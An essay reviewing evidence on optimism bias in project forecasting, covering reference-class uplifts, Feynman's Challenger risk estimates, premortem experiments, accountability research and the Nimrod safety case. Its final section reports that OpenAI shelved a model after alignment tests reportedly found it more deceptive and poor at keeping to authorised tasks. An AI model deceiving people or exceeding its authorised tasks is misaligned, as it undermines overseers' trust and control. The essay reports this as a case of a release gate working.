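The Edinburgh figures show how much can depend on the choice of class. A narrow class contains projects that resemble the new one but may be too small to give reliable percentages, and a broad one may mix projects with very different risks. A promoter who knows the likely answers could choose whichever class gives the smallest uplift. Cantarelli and colleagues recommend clear criteria for including projects, and separate teams for making the estimate and applying the uplift. These measures limit manipulation, but people can still honestly disagree about which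 class to use. The review leaves to future research how much managers would differ if they chose classes independently from the same data.

Researchers also disagree about why projects overrun. Flyvbjerg blames optimism and strategic misrepresentation, which is deliberately understating cost, time or risk to win approval. Cities that compete for the same national funds, for example, have a reason to make their rail plans look cheap. He argues that honest technical errors would average out near zero and shrink as methods improve, whereas cost forecasts had stayed too low for 70 years. Honest errors need not average out near zero, though, because costs can rise much further than they can fall. An honest estimator who always gives the most likely cost will therefore be too low on average. Critics such as Peter Love put more weight on complexity, uncertainty and the limits of forecasting.

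An uplift can correct underestimates whatever their cause, provided the cause stays the same. But promoters who misrepresent costs can adapt to it. A promoter who wants a project to appear to cost £100 million after a 40% uplift can submit an estimate of £71 million. Her overrun will eventually enter the data and raise the uplift for others, but they can adapt too. Flyvbjerg therefore expects little from the method where misrepresentation is the main problem, unless inaccurate forecasts carry penalties and independent reviewers check them. Kahneman was more hopeful, and told Park that the method should also reduce deliberate bias if independent agencies carry out the check. Park takes the British results as support for Kahneman, but they cannot settle the matter because the study did not establish which estimates had been dishonest. In a long case study of a Danish public megaproject, Tim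 Themsen found no improvement in the estimates, which he attributed to the politics of the estimating process.

A larger budget may also encourage spending. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that people in construction say reserves get spent simply because they are there. He recommends combining uplifts with tight contracts and incentives to control costs, and later work proposes making the reserve harder for the project team to access. In Park's data, half of the British projects finished at least 4.8% under budget, so their managers did not spend everything available, though they might have spent less with smaller budgets. Cantarelli and colleagues call for research that follows projects after the uplift. They worry that a political compromise of 20% or 30% could be the worst option, because it would be too small to prevent an overrun but large enough to loosen cost control.

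Even when nobody wastes the reserve, cautious forecasts can stop projects that are worth building. The Cranfield review describes a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, which found that reference class forecasting would have stopped some worthwhile projects as well as some that lost money.

### When the disaster is not in the record

Uplifts deal with ordinary overruns better than with extreme ones. Of the 5,303 information technology projects in the 2020 database, half cost no more than their estimates, yet the average overrun was 42%, even with the most extreme 5% at each end excluded. A planner who based the uplift on the median project would therefore add nothing. Uplifts for extreme overruns also rest on few cases. With 46 rail projects, the uplift that leaves a 10% chance of overrun depends on the four or five worst. If a disaster has never happened, planners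 have no past cases to estimate its probability from.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reports that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

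A range safety officer had already compiled a reference class of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that a crewed vehicle must have a probability of success very close to 1. This is a clear example of the inside view. The officials set aside the record of similar cases because they considered theirs special, without showing that the differences had lowered the risk a thousandfold or more.

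They also appealed to their own run of successes. By the statistical rule of three, *n* independent trials without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 3/*n* at the 95% confidence level. For example, if each trial has a 3% chance of failure, the chance of 100 successes in a row is 0.97^100, or about 5%, so a clean record of 100 trials rules out failure rates above about 3%.

Before Challenger, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, which puts the upper 95% confidence limit on the loss rate at about 12% per flight. A run of 24 successes had a 79% chance if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was right and was almost certain if the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 was right, so the record was little help in choosing between them. To support the managers' figure from its flight record alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. By the time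 the fleet retired in 2011, it had flown 135 missions and lost two shuttles, or about 1 in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

Even the rule of three is optimistic, since it assumes that each trial is independent and carries the same risk. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on some earlier flights but not others, and nobody fully understood why. Officials claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test. Feynman replied that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so the damage was a sign of danger rather than evidence of a safety margin.

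A new technology may have no reference class, and a short record without failures is little evidence of how often rare failures occur. Planners can use a wider class instead, as Feynman did with rockets. No fusion power plant exists yet, so researchers estimating the cost of one have proposed using other projects of similar novelty and complexity. The forecast depends heavily on which projects count as similar, so a range across several classes reflects the uncertainty better than a single figure.

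Planners can also look at events that happen more often than disasters, such as near misses and failures of parts in tests. The shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds, the equivalent of some 500 missions, with perhaps 16 serious failures. Thirteen came in the first half of that time and three in the second. From this, Feynman guessed that at least one more surprise would occur in the next 250,000 seconds, which is a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The engineers also disagreed among themselves, with those at the manufacturer putting the total probability of failure at 1 in 10,000 and those at NASA's Marshall centre putting it at 1 in 300. By the rule of three, it would take about 900 mission-length engine runs without a failure to support the Marshall figure from successes alone, and about 30,000 to support the manufacturer's.

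## Premortems and accountability

When there are too few past cases to show how often disasters happen, planners have to look for the causes of failure in the plan itself. An exercise such as the premortem can prompt them to do this, and so can the expectation of having to justify their judgment to someone. Researchers have tested both approaches but have seldom checked whether either makes forecasts more accurate.

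### How a premortem works

The psychologist Gary Klein described the exercise in *Performing a Project Premortem* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2007). (He is not the William Klein who worked with Weinstein.) After the team hears the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone then spends a few minutes alone writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally keep quiet about for fear of giving offence. Starting with the project manager, each person in turn reads out a different reason until the list is complete. Afterwards the manager looks through it for ways to strengthen the plan.

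Criticizing a plan may seem disloyal in an ordinary discussion of risks, but a premortem requires it, because the leader starts by telling the team to assume the project has failed. In one of Gary Klein's examples, a team was preparing software for military planners. A member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting wrote that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops people used in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

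That example suggests a premortem may work largely by getting people to share what they already know, which would improve a plan even if nobody had been too optimistic about it. But Gary Klein also thinks the exercise tempers people who are overinvested in a project, and this is the claim that bears on optimism bias.

### The 30% claim

Gary Klein's article cites one study, which he says found a 30% improvement in people's ability "to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" when they imagined that the event had already happened. Consultants and managers have repeated the figure ever since.

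In *Back to the Future* (1989), Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain or merely possible. Placing the event in the past made little difference, but people who explained an event that had definitely happened, or definitely would, gave longer explanations with more specific incidents than people who explained a merely possible one. Collins, in *The premortem*, puts the increase in the number of reasons at about 30% and notes that the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons.

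The participants gave more reasons, but nobody showed that they made better forecasts, so the experiment provides no basis for the word "correctly". If a team lists thirteen reasons instead of ten, the extra three may include the one that matters, or they may all be irrelevant.

The claim had changed again by 2017, when EFCOG, a group of contractors who run sites for the US Department of Energy, published *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*. The paper cited Gary Klein's article and said that studies had shown an increase of up to 30% in the ability to identify risks.

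### Tests of the premortem

Soll, Milkman and Payne wrote in *A User's Guide to Debiasing* (2015) that imagining a failure in a premortem should in principle dampen excessive optimism, but that more research was needed. There is still little research, and most of it concerns confidence rather than optimism.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, using one of five procedures. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, their confidence rose again, most of all in the premortem group. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a university's plan for dealing with a possible security breach. Confidence fell more among those who imagined that the plan had failed than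 among those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone rather than in a group made no significant difference.

Nobody carried out these plans, so we can't tell whether the students were too confident to begin with. Suppose plans of a certain kind succeed 60% of the time. A team that gives such plans an 80% chance will average a Brier score of 0.56. If a premortem lowers the team's estimate to 60%, the score improves to 0.48, but if it lowers the estimate to 30%, the score worsens to 0.66. Both changes would be reductions in confidence by the experiments' measure.

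The evidence that premortems help people find problems is better. Gallop and Bischoff (2016), whose experiment Collins describes, randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Each team then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which method each team had used, scored the risks for creativity and plausibility. The premortem teams found significantly more risks that scored highly on both, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to identify the risks that planners had missed in the historical case behind the exercise. This is stronger evidence that premortems find real dangers than a count of reasons, although it comes from only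 one case.

EFCOG, the Energy Department contractors' group, had records of 39 premortems at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. They produced 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session of about three hours. On the projects with a finished risk register, 313 of the 425 risks (74%) came from the premortem, and later reviews of each part of the project added the other 26%. This is probably evidence of efficiency, as EFCOG claims, but the premortem always came first, so its participants could list the obvious risks and later reviewers only had to look for what was missing. The later reviews also found about the same proportion of serious risks as the premortems, which suggests that the premortems missed roughly a quarter of the serious risks, a lot for a nuclear site.

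Teams can identify a problem in a premortem and still not act on it. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed 68 people in ten teams through a year-long project. In an early premortem, the teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure and 16.7 ways of dealing with them. One of the main reasons was that the games were too complex, yet few teams scaled back their designs. This looks very much like the planning fallacy, in that people could describe the problem without allowing for it in their own plans.

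*Problems with Premortems*, a poster by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), reports four studies with 2,345 people in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or solved anagrams. Some then did a premortem, in which they imagined doing badly and listed reasons. Others imagined doing well, imagined an outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did nothing. The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it tended to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely than the others to act to improve their results.

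Gandhi and colleagues regard this blame as a bias that the premortem makes worse. It can still be useful to a planner, because a cause that nobody can control is a reason to allow more time or money, but it does little good if people use it as an excuse not to change the plan. The participants also worked alone, without a manager to review the list afterwards, so the result may apply less to a team that follows the full procedure.

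The most encouraging test measured what happened when people carried out their plans. *Premortem light*, a 2016 talk at Michigan Technological University, reported on 48 officer cadets who worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. Each team used a short premortem for half the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the premortem, the teams made better plans, got stuck on one idea less often and made fewer errors, without taking longer overall. A later thesis on the exercises reports the same advantages but gives the number of cadets as 52.

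Here the premortem improved results, at least on short tasks that a team could plan and finish in one go. With so few teams, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The cadets' performance also doesn't show whether they became better at predicting it. The same thesis compared the premortem with asking people for a worst-case scenario. The premortem produced more reasons in an experiment with 82 people but not in another with 72, so the form of the exercise may matter less than its advocates think.

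### When accountability helps

The game developers could ignore their own list because nobody required them to explain why. Accountability is supposed to prevent this, but Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and concluded that it can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on how it is set up.

Accountability is most likely to help if people learn about it before they commit themselves. Someone who has already announced a date will put their effort into defending it. It also helps if people do not know what their audience thinks, because they then have to anticipate objections from several directions and cannot take the easy course of agreeing. Finally, it helps if the audience judges how people reached their conclusion (process accountability) and not just how things turned out (outcome accountability).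 People who will answer only for the result may cling to a failing plan in the hope of rescuing it. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people must also respect the audience, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment.

An experiment with drivers only partly meets these conditions. Most drivers think they are better than average. In *Illusory Self-Assessments* (1997), Frank McKenna and Lynn Myers reported that drivers who expected a test of their driving rated their skill lower than drivers who did not. These drivers knew about the test before they gave their ratings, as the first condition requires. But a driving test measures performance, not the reasoning behind a self-rating, so outcome accountability was enough to lower the ratings. The lower ratings were not necessarily more accurate, and some drivers may have just wanted to avoid embarrassment.

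Expecting to be checked did not have this effect on the students in Buehler's second study. The reason may be that a driver can do little to change how she performs on a test in the next hour, while a student who predicts an early finish can still believe she will finish early.

Having an audience can even make predictions worse. In *The Social Implications of Planning* (2006), Stephanie Pezzo, Mark Pezzo and Eric Stone found that people were more optimistic about when they would finish a task if they told the experimenter their prediction than if they gave it anonymously. We would expect this from Lerner and Tetlock's second condition, since people can easily guess that a listener would prefer an early date. The participants also didn't have to defend their reasoning. A manager who asks for a completion date in front of the whole team creates much the same situation.

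Professionals face the same pressure. In the experiment reported in *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Those who had to answer for their views sometimes emphasised what the people they answered to would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

Even well-designed accountability can fail if the bias doesn't come from a lack of effort. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) sent family doctors in Iowa a description of a woman who might have a blood clot in her lung, and 191 replied. The doctors first said whether the chance of a clot was above or below an arbitrary number, either 1% or 90%, and then gave their own estimate. Half the questionnaires opened with a notice that a patient advocacy group would review the answers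 and might call with questions. These doctors also had to justify their answers in writing.

| | Average estimate after seeing 1% | Average estimate after seeing 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Not accountable | 24% | 53% |
| Accountable | 21% | 54% |

The arbitrary number moved the estimates by about 30 percentage points, and accountability made no significant difference, even though the doctors knew about the review in advance and had to explain their reasoning. They may have guessed that a patients' group would favour caution, but that would have raised all the estimates, so it does not explain why the gap remained. A likely explanation, from Soll and colleagues, is that accountability makes people try harder, which helps only when laziness caused the error and people know the right method. If the doctors did not notice the number's influence, they could not correct for it by trying harder.

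The comparison is somewhat uncertain because doctors who received the notice were only about half as likely to reply. Brewer and colleagues found no differences in age, sex or experience that would explain the result. The notice did have an effect in other cases in the same questionnaire, where accountable doctors were more prone to a different error, in which adding an option to a list changes the choice between the options already there. For planners, a launch date mentioned early on could act like the arbitrary number, and a later demand for justification might not remove its influence.

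The preference for judging process also has exceptions. The chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews the experiments in its favour but notes blind spots in that research. In a ten-month forecasting tournament, researchers randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their reasoning, for their accuracy, for both or for neither. Accountable forecasters were more accurate than the others, and those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for their reasoning. Process accountability was better at getting people to share useful knowledge. Unlike most research on accountability and optimism, this experiment measured accuracy directly. But the forecasters answered many questions and soon learned the results, which is rarely possible for a team building one aircraft or power station.

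### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that fuel had most likely escaped and ignited on a hot air pipe. Engineers had recently finished a safety case for the Nimrod, which was meant to find dangers like this one. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate.

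Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as paperwork. Like the officials who defended the space shuttle, they took a run of successes as proof of safety, although engineers had changed the aircraft long after it entered service by adding equipment for mid-air refuelling.

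The safety case had plenty of formal accountability. BAE Systems, the company that did most of the analysis, had to document its reasoning for the Ministry of Defence, and the ministry had hired another company, QinetiQ, as an independent adviser. At a meeting in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had completed the task, though it had left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. These included the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft. QinetiQ supported the work without reading BAE's reports.

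The arrangement did poorly against Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. The fleet was already flying, so the ministry had committed itself long before anyone wrote the safety case, and everyone knew which conclusion it hoped for. The engineers did have to show their reasoning, but people feel little pressure to think when nobody examines it. BAE also concealed how much work remained, which is closer to strategic misrepresentation than to optimism. An independent reviewer who read the reports could have caught the optimism or the concealment.

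Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that their writers would look for danger. Like a premortem, the new name was meant to change the assumption that people start from. It would not have fixed QinetiQ's failure to read the reports.

### A release standard at OpenAI

A recent decision at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had the opposite result. The company dropped the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI has since written in *Managing frontier AI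 risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

The case shows that a standard can stop a product even after a company has planned its release, if someone runs the tests and has the authority to act on a bad result. The Nimrod safety case had no such stopping point, since the aircraft kept flying while 40% of the hazards remained open. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and made the decision itself, so the case is not evidence that outside review works. One cancelled release also doesn't show how often a flawed model passes.

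It reveals even less about optimism, because the tests measured the model's behaviour, not the judgment of the people who built it. The company would have shelved the model whether those people expected it to pass easily or had doubted it for months. To find out whether they were too optimistic, OpenAI would need their predictions from before the tests, both for the models that passed and for the one that failed.
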